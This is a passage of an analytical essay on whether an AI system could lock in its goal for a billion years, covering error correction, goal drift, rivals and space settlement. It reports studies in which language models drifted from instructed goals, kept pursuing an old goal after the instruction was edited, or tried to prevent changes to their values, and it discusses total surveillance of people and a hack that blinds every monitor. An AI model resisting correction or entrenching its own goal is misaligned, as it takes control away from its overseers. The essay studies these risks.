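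A rough calculation suggests that storing the goal on several machines could keep it free of errors for a very long time. If 1 in 1,000 machines is silently faulty, a random group of five has about a one in 100 million chance of containing three or more faulty ones. If an operator replaces the whole group every five years, this will happen about twice in a billion years. With groups of seven, the chance of ever having a faulty majority over the same period is below 1%. A faulty majority would do harm only if the faulty machines corrupted the same data. The calculation does not hold if all the machines share a design flaw, so a careful operator might want to buy from several manufacturers.

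Using different hardware makes it harder to vote on computations, but not on stored bits. Computers round off their results, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Meta reports that its training results on AMD and Nvidia chips agree to within 0.3% on a standard measure of error. That is close enough for training, but voting requires exact matches. Designers could solve this by specifying every rounding step, though this would probably slow the computation.

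These figures all describe hardware on Earth. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent errors from temporary disturbances, such as radiation, are comparatively rare on Earth but may matter more for proposed data centres in space. A civilisation that left Earth to escape the ageing Sun would presumably have to plan for such errors.

### Shared software and faulty repair

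A software fault could defeat redundancy even when all the hardware works. Organisations usually run the same program on all their machines, so if it contains a mistake, every copy will give the same wrong answer and a vote among them won't reveal the error. Lei and colleagues saw a sign of this risk when a bug in the training software wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Their system caught it only because two runs of the same computation gave different results.

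The repair program is especially dangerous because it has permission to change every copy. A bad update could make it overwrite correct data with errors and ruin all five sites in a day. An operator could reduce this risk by updating one site at a time, having separate teams write different versions of the program, and keeping some copies that no software can alter. These measures would also help against an attacker. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because centralised power might let one hack cause worldwide problems.

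They are less worried about accidental faults that spread like a virus. Biological viruses evolve because copying errors in their genes produce variation, and error correction would practically eliminate such errors in software. AI systems would still vary somewhat because they would have different experiences, but supervisors could watch for any bug that seemed to be copying itself.

A repair can also appear to work when it hasn't. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every offline test, but the corruption returned a month later. The five-site plan assumes that someone notices every loss immediately. If it instead took a month to notice and restore a lost site, all five would fail within the same month about 300 times in a billion years. The operator would need eight sites to get back to a 99% chance of success.

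### Ageing media and the need for maintenance

Voting doesn't help if every copy decays at about the same rate. A hard drive eventually loses its magnetism, so one left alone for a billion years would be blank no matter how the data was encoded. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) says that hard disks and magnetic tapes degrade within years or decades.

Glass is a more durable alternative. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes a way to write data with a laser inside glass, including the borosilicate glass used in kitchen cookware. A plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick can hold 4.84 terabytes, so a petabyte would fit on about 207 plates. Ageing tests suggest that the data would remain readable for 10,000 years even at 290°C, and for longer at room temperature. Nature Asia notes that this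 estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica* (2026) says that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

Durable media help mainly because they need copying less often, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake. Over a billion years, someone would have to copy the record about 100,000 times if it was on glass that lasts ten thousand years, compared with 200 million times if it was on disks that last five. For a 90% chance of success overall, each round of copying could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the record on glass, or about a one-in-2-billion chance on disks.

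The petabyte calculation therefore assumes a working civilisation that can generate electricity, make new hardware and replace whatever wears out. Every site depends on those industries, so they are another possible common cause of failure. A civilisation able to preserve its goal could probably protect the information its industries need in the same way, by storing factory designs alongside the goal and running the machines that operate the factories on error-corrected hardware. But a stored design can't make up for a lost source of energy or a missing raw material.

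Glass could also preserve the record through an interruption. If industry collapsed for a thousand years, every disk would be unreadable, but the glass plates would probably survive. Someone would then have to build a machine to read them. In the meantime no system would be acting on the goal, and whoever rebuilt civilisation would have no particular reason to build a system that pursued it again.

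### What redundancy costs

A system that stored everything 25 times could use only 4% of its capacity for distinct data. This might be a serious handicap against a rival that made no backups, which could store 25 times as much with the same equipment. Even a system with no rivals might accept some risk to its goal in the distant future in exchange for ten times as much usable storage now.

The usual answer is that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, need this much protection. Suppose a system holds 1,000 petabytes of data and one petabyte is crucial. Storing that petabyte 25 times increases the total to 1,024 petabytes, or by 2.4%. If 10% of the data were crucial, the system would need 3.4 times its original storage. More efficient codes could also reduce the 25-fold figure by replacing the five copies at each site.

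Protecting computation from errors need not slow it much either. A system can look for signs of an error and repeat only the suspicious steps, instead of doing everything several times. The method that Lei and colleagues used at ByteDance slowed training by 0.86%. The slowdown was small partly because the method checked only a sample of some operations, and it missed at least one faulty GPU. A system that needed near-certainty would have to accept a larger slowdown. Operators already give up more than 0.86% of their training time to guard against crashes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that saving progress takes 12–43% of the time in large training runs.

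Redundancy may even give a system a competitive advantage. Random errors could split it into conflicting factions that a united enemy could easily defeat, much as cancer harms an animal when some of its cells stop cooperating. A rival that didn't care about preserving its goal for a billion years would then still have reason to prevent most errors.

How much of its resources a system would choose to spend on protecting its goal from errors depends on the goal. If additional resources eventually stopped being useful to it, a system with vast resources could easily spare enough for the extra copies. A system that always wanted more resources would care about using distant galaxies well, which it could do only if its goal lasted until it reached them. A system that gave little weight to the far future might not bother with the extra copies.

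The answer about crucial files also assumes that the system can tell which files those are. This is easy if its goal is a separate document, but a goal might depend on everything an AI has learned. The system would then have to protect the AI's whole mind, and protect a new version whenever the AI learned something. Voting could show whether the copies of each version matched, but not whether the new version still had the old goal.

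## Does an unchanged record keep behaviour unchanged?

Redundant storage can preserve a description of a goal exactly for a billion years, but whatever acts on that description has to keep learning about the world. In Forethought's paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. Some programs are designed to make an AI learn, so they can change what it does even when they run correctly.

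Suppose five identical AIs read the same thousand reports, update their habits in the same way, and all end up caring slightly less about honesty. No bit has flipped and the copies still match, so a vote among them finds no disagreement. The error correction then protects the new version as reliably as it protected the old one.

### Where the goal sits

How much this matters depends on how the AI stores its goal. Engineers might put the goal in a separate component, such as a file containing a utility function, that the rest of the system consults for every choice. Learning would then change the AI's knowledge and habits but not the file. When the reader Jim Buhler asked about this case in an online discussion of Forethought's paper, Finnveden agreed that storing the file with enough redundancy would be a straightforward way to preserve the goal.

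Finnveden had mostly been imagining a different kind of system. Humans are the only general intelligence we know, and our values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AGI's goal has the same form, no single file contains it, and any new habit could shift it a little. Today's language models combine the two arrangements. They read an operator's instructions as separate text, but the tendencies they acquire in training are spread across billions of weights.

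Storing the goal in a separate file doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour either. The instruction "create happy minds" has no effect unless another part of the system can identify minds and distinguish the happy ones. That part has to learn, so the AI could start applying the instruction differently even if the file stayed the same.

### How a goal can change without any fault

Learning is the most familiar cause of drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people's goals change when they go hungry, grow older, come under social pressure or hear a new argument. They suggest that this is partly because such changes helped people's ancestors. Evolution gave humans substitute goals instead of a direct aim of reproductive success, and the most useful substitutes vary with age and circumstances. If developers could build an AI that aimed at almost exactly what its training rewarded, training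 would be much less likely to favour an AI whose goals change.

This makes it plausible that drift from learning would be exceptionally rare, though the paper does not predict this. The argument is weaker for a near miss, where the AI's goal already differs from what its makers meant to reward, so more training of the same kind might reduce the difference. An AI in control of its own training would presumably avoid that.

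A goal can also change because the concepts in it change. Suppose an AI's goal is to create as many happy minds as possible, and it runs each mind on five machines that vote to guard against faults. Its makers never said whether this counts as one mind or five. If it counts as one, a million machines hold 200,000 minds. If every running copy counts, the same machines hold a million, and the AI could score as well by running one mind a million times as by running a million different minds. If that one mind had a flaw like those in MisconfiguredMinds, so would every copy.

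In 2011, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what an AI faces when its picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goal no longer clearly refer to anything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention his work and think this kind of drift is especially hard to handle. Most goals rely on concepts the AI has learned, and it's unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift.

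Self-modification is the third cause. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, argues that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed" to go wrong somewhere in a billion successive self-modifications, because each one has an independent chance of failure. If that chance is q, the calculation is the same as for the hazard rate, with modifications in place of years. A 90% chance of getting through a billion modifications requires q to be about 1 in 10 billion. Over a billion years, that is only one modification a year, and an AI that changed itself every day would need q to be about 3 in 10 trillion.

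"Guaranteed" is too strong, because q, like a hazard rate, could fall quickly enough for the total risk to stay small. The AI could also stop after a thousand modifications, in which case q would only need to be as low as about 1 in 10,000. The argument also treats every failure as permanent. If other copies noticed and reversed 999 of every 1,000 failures, q could be a thousand times higher for the same total risk.

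Yudkowsky's preferred solution is an AI that proves each change correct before making it. He claims only that such an AI has some chance of working if its makers get everything else right. The approach is attractive because the risk depends much less on the number of changes. If there is a 90% chance that the method of proof is sound, and a sound method never approves a bad change, the AI has a 90% chance of making a billion or even a trillion changes without a bad one.

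Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult to produce. The most plausible route to AGI seems to him to be improvised learning systems that people often can't interpret. He also suspects there may be a fundamental trade-off between how easily someone can prove things about a system and how freely it can learn. A less intelligent AI would also have to decide whether it approves of a more intelligent successor, a problem the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls Vingean reflection.

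Drift could end a near miss, but we shouldn't expect it to repair one. If an AI has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is, a random change to that idea could leave the minds the AI creates better or worse off, and the new idea is unlikely to match exactly what its makers meant.

### Going back to the original

Since learning can cause drift, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving the most power to the AI systems that have learned the least since they were last known to be sound. An institution could store its goal as a mind and start that mind afresh whenever a difficult decision arises. The mind would have had no earlier chance to drift. It would learn only what it needed for the case, give a ruling and shut down.

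But learning what it needs to know may change it. A judge stored in the year 2100 who had to settle a dispute in the year one million might first need to learn several new sciences, and there would be many ways to summarise the case. The institution could start up several copies, give each a different summary or a different order of arguments, and let them discuss the result. Some copies could also advise on what to tell the others.

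The institution would still have to decide whether a judge who reached a surprising conclusion had drifted or had simply understood something new. The paper suggests three signs of drift:

- The original stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed version contradicts them.
- A less-informed copy, on hearing a short and faithful summary of the new view, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
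- The conclusion depends on something that the judges themselves think should be irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

These tests would detect many kinds of drift, but the second would also flag some moral progress as drift. Many medieval Christians, given an accurate summary of modern views on religion, would have concluded that their descendants had broken a rule they never wanted broken. An institution that rejected every change it would have rejected in the past could preserve its goal very well, along with any mistake in it.

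Every other AI could then try to do whatever the judges would say. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with a very complex goal would probably favour this arrangement. If each AI kept its own interpretation, AIs in different places might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. The judges would be a single point of failure, although the institution could have several groups of them and settle their disagreements before anyone acted. Distance is a harder problem, because a question from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive.

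Tomasik considers a similar proposal in which an AGI keeps a human around and asks for approval before any big action. He doubts that a person could understand a galaxy-wide network of fast computers well enough to have a sensible opinion, since voters already struggle to judge which policies would produce the results they want. A stored AGI might do better, but it would face a similar problem whenever the systems it judged were far more capable than it was.

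For routine work, the institution could reset its AI systems often. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting on any day it spends learning. After ten years without a reset, the chance that it has drifted is 31%. If the institution returns it to its original state every night, it still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting each day, but any drift lasts only until that night's reset.

The AI also forgets whatever it learned that day. This is fine for a guard or a clerk, but a scientist may need years of knowledge to make a discovery. The institution could use copies that had learned less to supervise and test such long-running systems. Resetting a mind could also be seriously wrong if the mind matters morally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on humans, and that an unscrupulous institution might use them anyway.

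### What voting can remove

Voting corrects errors in judgements much as it does in stored bits. If each copy of the judge gets 10% of decisions wrong, and the copies err independently, a majority of eleven copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With 39 copies, that falls to about 1 in 10 billion.

Independent errors are harder to arrange for minds than for bits, because all copies of a mind start with the same beliefs and ways of reasoning. Suppose that a shared flaw makes every copy get the same 1% of decisions wrong, and that each copy errs independently on 10% of the rest.

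| Number of copies | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

Beyond about eleven copies, almost all the remaining errors come from the shared flaw, and adding more copies doesn't reduce them. Giving the copies different information would help only where the flaw depends on how someone presents the case. The institution could instead consult minds with different designs, as some companies compare chips of different designs, but those minds might disagree about the goal. The institution would then need a way to decide which of them had understood the goal correctly.

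If every copy has the same near-miss goal, such as one based on a slightly wrong definition of happiness, the copies' votes will be unanimous and the error will remain.

### Refusing to learn

An institution that still worried about drift could avoid its causes. Forethought's paper suggests that if some argument kept making copies disagree with their earlier selves, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best. It could also design weak AI systems that recognise the argument and keep everyone else away from it. More drastically, it could forbid philosophy, in which case a goal might last indefinitely even if careful thought would show it to be incoherent.

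Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think technological progress alone is unlikely to change an institution's values. But an institution that wanted never to face a dilemma it hadn't considered in advance could also stop technological progress, preferably after developing the space travel it would need to outlast the Earth.

They also suggest that all institutions that keep thinking seriously about ethics might end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. This might happen if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover. An AI with a near-miss goal might then correct that goal by thinking about ethics. But if it judged the future by its present goal, as Omohundro's book lover does, it would have a motive to stop thinking about ethics as soon as it saw that its goal would change.

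Given all these options, the paper concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. This fairly modest confidence depends partly on the institution's willingness to accept stagnation. Someone who thinks no powerful system would give up philosophy and new technology should put less weight on this conclusion.

### The false-argument objection

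Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, doubts that refusing to learn would be enough. In an October 2022 comment on Forethought's paper, he imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. It fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. One of its AIs then finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is false, but the civilisation accepts it because of a widespread flaw in its reasoning, and adopts a design that actually maximises something other than pleasure.

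In this scenario, the record of the goal never changes and everyone sincerely tries to follow it. A vote wouldn't help because the voters share the flaw, and a fresh copy of the original mind probably has it too. A near miss could therefore begin long after lock-in, perhaps with galaxies full of minds that everyone mistakenly believes are happy.

The civilisation would have to be remarkably good at spotting false arguments. If it considers one proposal of this kind every century, it will consider 10 million in a billion years. To have a 90% chance of never adopting a harmful one, it must be fooled by no more than about one in 100 million.

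Dai considers whether the civilisation could lock in one specific design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. The AIs would then not switch to a new design because of a false argument, but the original design might be flawed or very inefficient. They might also accept a different false argument and change their strategy while keeping the design. His example is acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate or affect each other. An AI might wrongly conclude that doing something different here would get more hedonium made elsewhere in the universe.

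Finnveden broadly agreed, replying that it remains open how reliably a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about difficult questions would reach the truth. The paper claims only that such a civilisation could remove the other sources of instability. The civilisation could also make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming for correctness would probably succeed, at least on questions with a well-defined right answer, because it's hard to stay wrong forever when many open-minded people have unlimited time to find the mistake. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

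This reply is more reassuring about a civilisation that wants to correct itself than about a locked-in near miss. Open-minded reviewers might eventually notice that the new hedonium doesn't produce pleasure, and switch back. But the institutions best protected against drift are the least open to new arguments, so they would be less likely to discover a mistake they had already made. They might also have destroyed or rebuilt whatever they would need to fix it.

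Dai asked how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked all flawed reasoning. Finnveden answered that the civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative". Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai questioned whether work on technology could be kept separate from philosophy, since new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely.

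He also argued that if the only workable method of lock-in loses 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss is more important to know about than the method's feasibility. He conceded that this criticism of the paper might be unfair, since he already accepted that lock-in was feasible for anyone willing to make extreme sacrifices. In a near miss, stagnation could even reduce the harm. An AI that refused to develop better technology would probably control fewer galaxies and create fewer unhappy minds, although it might keep those it had for longer.

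### Whether correction can reach every level

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety writer who credits his reasoning to the systems theorist Forrest Landry, makes a more general objection. He thinks people with backgrounds in mathematics and physics often treat error correction as if it worked at every level of a system, even though each level needs its own kind. Engineers protect stored bits with redundant copies and network messages with checksums. Neither measure stops a malicious program that arrives intact, so engineers add virus detection. Virus detection doesn't reveal whether someone has trained a neural network to misbehave when given a secret trigger. What counts as an error also becomes less clear at each higher level.

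Ellen adds that no system could monitor all its own effects. It takes many components to work out what one component does to its surroundings, and the effects of those components would need monitoring too. Checking also takes time, so a small side effect might set off a chain of others before the system noticed the first. Some of these effects might help the components that caused them to survive and spread. He concludes that no AGI could reliably keep itself aligned with human needs.

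The point about levels is correct, and it agrees with what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede. A perfect checksum on a neural network proves only that its weights haven't changed, not that the network will behave well.

The argument about monitoring goes too far, because a system doesn't have to track every cause in order to correct the effects that matter. A vote among five copies repairs a flipped bit whether the cause was a cosmic ray or a worn-out chip. The parts that take the votes can also fail, but von Neumann's circuits still work if those failures are rare enough.

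Whether small side effects escape correction depends on how quickly they multiply. Suppose each one causes r others, on average, before the system corrects it. If r is 0.5, one side effect leads to an average total of two, including itself, and the chain dies out. If r is 1.1, the number of new side effects per round grows about 14,000-fold over a hundred rounds. Designers would have to find out whether r is above or below one, and the answer might differ for different kinds of side effect. Ellen is right that nobody can assume r is below one, but he doesn't show that it must be above one.

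Part of his objection still holds. Voting circuits work because a bit has two permitted values and the designer can say which is correct, but there is no list of permitted readings for a goal. If an AI disagrees with its original about a new kind of mind, the disagreement can only be settled by another judgement about what the goal means, and that judgement could be wrong in the same way. Ellen's argument is about whether people could keep an AGI safe for humans, but if it succeeded, it would also apply to an AI trying to preserve its own near-miss goal.

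### Drift in today's language models

Experiments with language models offer a small test of whether an unchanged record keeps behaviour unchanged. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a language model the portfolio manager of an imaginary investment firm. A written instruction at the start gave it the goal of either minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or maximising profits, and the model could reread this instruction at every step. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch. The researchers scored drift as the fall in the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal. A model that invested 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

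All four models drifted. After 30 steps with a simple instruction, their scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to maximise profits. A more forceful instruction, which told the model that this was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. So the models could keep to the goal, even though they drifted under the simple instruction.

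Another test checked for "intrinsification", in which an AI comes to treat a means, such as making money, as its goal. The model had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few of the stocks it had bought earlier. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action.

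Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain it by itself. When they replaced the model's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense examples, which suggests the models were partly imitating what they appeared to have done before. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

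Newer models did much better on the same kind of test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, including two that had resisted the pressure when they started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the instructed goal. In a longer test that began with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money in the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones.

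The newer models had not drifted themselves, but they began to drift after reading a record of another model drifting. Fresh copies could fail in the same way, much as a new judge might be corrupted by reading a corrupt predecessor's files. Menon and colleagues also ran trials in a simulated emergency room, which suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Some of the apparent drift in their work came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled with a vaguer version of the instruction but consistently followed a more explicit one.

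Drift can also tend in one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, a 2026 paper, describes agents that wrote software over many steps under a constraint that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security. They were much more likely to break a constraint that opposed their strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than one that supported those values. A vote among copies can't cancel this kind of drift, because all the copies lean the same way. If a stored goal conflicted with tendencies that an AI had acquired in training, its behaviour might gradually shift towards those tendencies.

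One possible remedy is to hold more of the goal outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in agents that run for hundreds or thousands of steps. In "commitment drift", the goal drops out of the model's later input. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the input, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it is about. The paper describes a separate external repair for each. A reminder can fix commitment drift, but in binding drift it would only repeat a goal that is already in the model's input.

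Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to. A similar-looking test by Menon and colleagues is harder to interpret. They gave models the goal of maximising profits for 15 steps, then edited the original instruction to make the goal cutting emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while a version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. The models that didn't switch may have missed the edit, or they may have detected it and still followed the earlier pattern.

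Either way, changing the record did not reliably change the behaviour. So even if people discovered a near miss early and corrected the stored goal, the AI might still act on the old one, even if it did not resist the correction.

None of this gives us a usable estimate for a billion years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, so we can be 95% confident only that it would make one in less than about 1.25% of such runs (1 in 80). To show that the rate was below 1 in 10 billion, researchers would need about 30 billion clean runs, and the result would cover only situations like those tested. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that behaviour could degrade in nearly half of long-running agents, but that figure comes from a simulation and depends on its designers' assumptions.

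Longer runs of the trading experiments wouldn't solve the problem. The models accumulated text to read, but their weights stayed fixed, they encountered no discovery that upset their concepts, and they didn't redesign themselves. A locked-in AI would have to keep its goals through all three kinds of change. We can also infer little from GPT-4o mini's failures about what a dominant system could achieve with centuries to work on preserving its goals, especially since several newer models held the same goal under the same kind of pressure.

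## Could rivals, alien civilisations or physics end it?

An AI whose goal never changes can still lose the power to pursue it if a rival takes over or a disaster wrecks its machines. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant system could deal with nearly all such dangers. The main exceptions they name are alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources.

### Rivals on Earth

If loyal AI systems replaced the soldiers, officials and workers whom past rulers needed, even a general strike would not threaten a dominant system. People could harm it only by doing something destructive, so it would have fewer threats to watch for. Forethought's paper suggests that the system would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or an institution of similar strength, and from settling parts of space it doesn't control.

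In the extreme case, the system could assign one AI to watch each person around the clock. The paper uses a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for eight graphics chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy then produced. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take 12 to 39 years and cut the cost to $700 billion a year.

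Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that stability would require anything this intrusive. They think censorship would probably be unnecessary too, unless hearing certain arguments could make the AI systems that keep the institution in power drift. Dissidents couldn't otherwise win those systems over. AI systems that don't share the goal would be harder to watch than people, since a watcher might not understand what a cleverer machine was planning. The dominant system might have to ban any AI better than its own.

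The system could also kill everyone and replace them with loyal AIs, but the paper calls this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". In a near miss, it could therefore keep a population alive and make it miserable without endangering itself. Any digital minds it created would run on its own computers, where it could monitor everything they did.

No system would catch every plot, but according to the paper, a serious attempt to overthrow the system would probably take many steps, each of which might give the plotters away. If a plot takes ten such steps and the monitors have an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the plot has a 1 in 10 billion chance of going unnoticed. With one such plot a year, the hazard rate would just meet the benchmark for a 90% chance of lasting a billion years.

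That calculation fails if one event can hide all ten steps, which is why cybersecurity, the main doubt raised in the paper, matters so much. If one plot in a million began with a hack that blinded every monitor, and then succeeded, the hazard rate would be 10,000 times the benchmark. The system could learn from attacks it survived, but it might not get the chance to learn from a successful hack of this kind.

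### When several powers remain

The argument so far depends on one system already being dominant. If several powers remain, none of them can search the others' territory for weapons, ban their AI research or keep their spacecraft on the ground. Each also loses some of its protection against drift, because a dominant system can stop inventing things or spend centuries checking a new AI before using it, but a power with armed rivals might fall behind if it did either.

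In the online discussion of the paper, Finnveden agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but he sees two ways such a world could still become stable. The powers could agree to set up institutions that enforce a compromise between them. Or each could make itself stable, with relations between them so predictable that little changes, for instance because defence is much easier than attack. He gives these outcomes a non-trivial probability, though he admits this is largely because they sound plausible and he hasn't heard a strong argument for any particular alternative.

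According to MacAskill, a lasting compromise between two countries would require them to design all the military and police AI on both sides to uphold the treaty. Each would also have to verify that the other had done so, perhaps by reading the systems' internal workings. Both could benefit by avoiding war. The arrangement would fail if either side could hide another loyalty in its systems, and Assadi's example of dishonest disarmament software shows how hard this can be to rule out.

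The terms of the compromise would matter a great deal in a near miss. Other powers might insist on a worldwide ban on creating miserable minds, which would limit the harm without changing the faulty goal. They might instead divide the territory and let each power do as it liked with its share. A near-miss AI with 10% of the resources might then cause only a tenth as much suffering, but the treaty would protect it from interference.

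Stability based on easy defence has tended not to last. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome these defences. He thinks the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it at technological maturity, when there would be no new weapons left to invent.

Forethought's paper also suggests that the world's values might settle without much deliberate effort if invention had ended, people had stopped dying of old age, anyone could easily give an AI any goal and keep it fixed, and AIs were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. In arguing for competition among AIs on Earth, Hanson largely denies the last of these conditions.

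### Colonies too far apart to supervise

Space settlement would split even a dominant system into parts that can't communicate quickly. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a colony at one edge could wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. A system whose only goal was to outlast the Earth could keep delays to a few years by settling a few nearby stars.

A system that wanted to create as many minds as possible would have reason to go much further, and it would probably have the energy to do so. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If a near-miss AI did this before anyone noticed the mistake, nobody could catch the spacecraft to correct their goals.

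Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that wide settlement is compatible with lock-in. Each expedition could carry the same well-protected goal, so the colonies would not need a common supervisor. They might come to pursue the goal in different ways, but they could carry identical rules for settling such differences when they met.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, expects colonisation to favour whoever spreads fastest. In his model, a colony grows at one star and then launches "seeds" towards others. If the seeds travel a distance x at speed v, and the colony grows for a time s before launching them, the frontier advances at an average speed of

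x / (s + x/v),

leaving out the time that a seed takes to stop.

Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. Colonies that grow for 80 years before launching advance at 10% of the speed of light. Colonies that launch after 30 years advance at 20%, and they soon take all the unclaimed stars ahead. In Hanson's model, this selection continues until the colonists at the front are moving as fast as they can without dying out. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each star then founds a new colony.

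Longer journeys weaken the effect. If each hop is 1,000 light-years, the two groups advance at 48% and 49% of the speed of light, because both spend nearly all their time travelling. *Space races* contrasts long-range settlement, which takes few generations, with Hanson's model, in which many generations of short hops give selection time to work. It adds that its own long-range model isn't optimised for speed, so competition might lead colonists to use other strategies.

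A goal is also more likely to be distorted if it is copied through more generations of colonies. Crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops of 10 light-years or 100 hops of 1,000. If each new colony has a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a distorted goal, the chance of at least one distortion along the way is about 10% with short hops and 0.1% with long ones.

Hanson's result depends on his stated assumptions that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached. A dominant system that sent out identical, error-corrected copies of one mind would remove most of the variation that selection needs. Hanson (2008) says that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He therefore disagrees with Forethought's paper mainly about whether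 anyone will have enough control when settlement begins.

In 2012 Shulman argued that selection might have little effect even without such control. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising at the same time. One wants to fill space with people leading happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second and create its happy people once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes must carry an instruction to do this, but they already carry so much equipment and information that the instruction might slow them by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

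Such a small handicap would eventually matter in an endless race, but the expansion of space limits this one. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so probes can only ever get to those within some billions of light-years. Hanson replied that the strategy would work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

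Shulman's argument applies equally to an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness. Such an AI could expand first and create its flawed minds afterwards, so competition for territory would delay the suffering but not prevent it.

Once colonies are independent, a goal can survive in some places and disappear in others. Suppose a system has 100 million colonies, each with a 10% chance of losing the goal over a billion years. About 10 million colonies will almost certainly lose it, and the other 90 million will keep it. If defence is easy, most of the suffering from a near miss would continue, because colonies that had dropped the goal couldn't stop the others. If attack is easy, any of the 10 million could start a conquest in pursuit of a new goal, although the colonies that kept the old one could also attack.

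Some writers expect space settlement to lead to constant conflict, as Thomas Hobbes expected among people without a common ruler. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Torres, calls this "Hobbesian" picture largely flawed but agrees that any long-term plan for space should take suffering risks into account. Colonies that shared an impersonal goal would have less to fight about than Torres's independent settlements, but if the shared goal was for each colony to gain power for itself, they could still go to war.

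### Natural disasters

Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. If that rate stayed constant, it would be about one in a million per year. An AI civilisation would need a rate 10,000 times lower to meet the billion-year benchmark.

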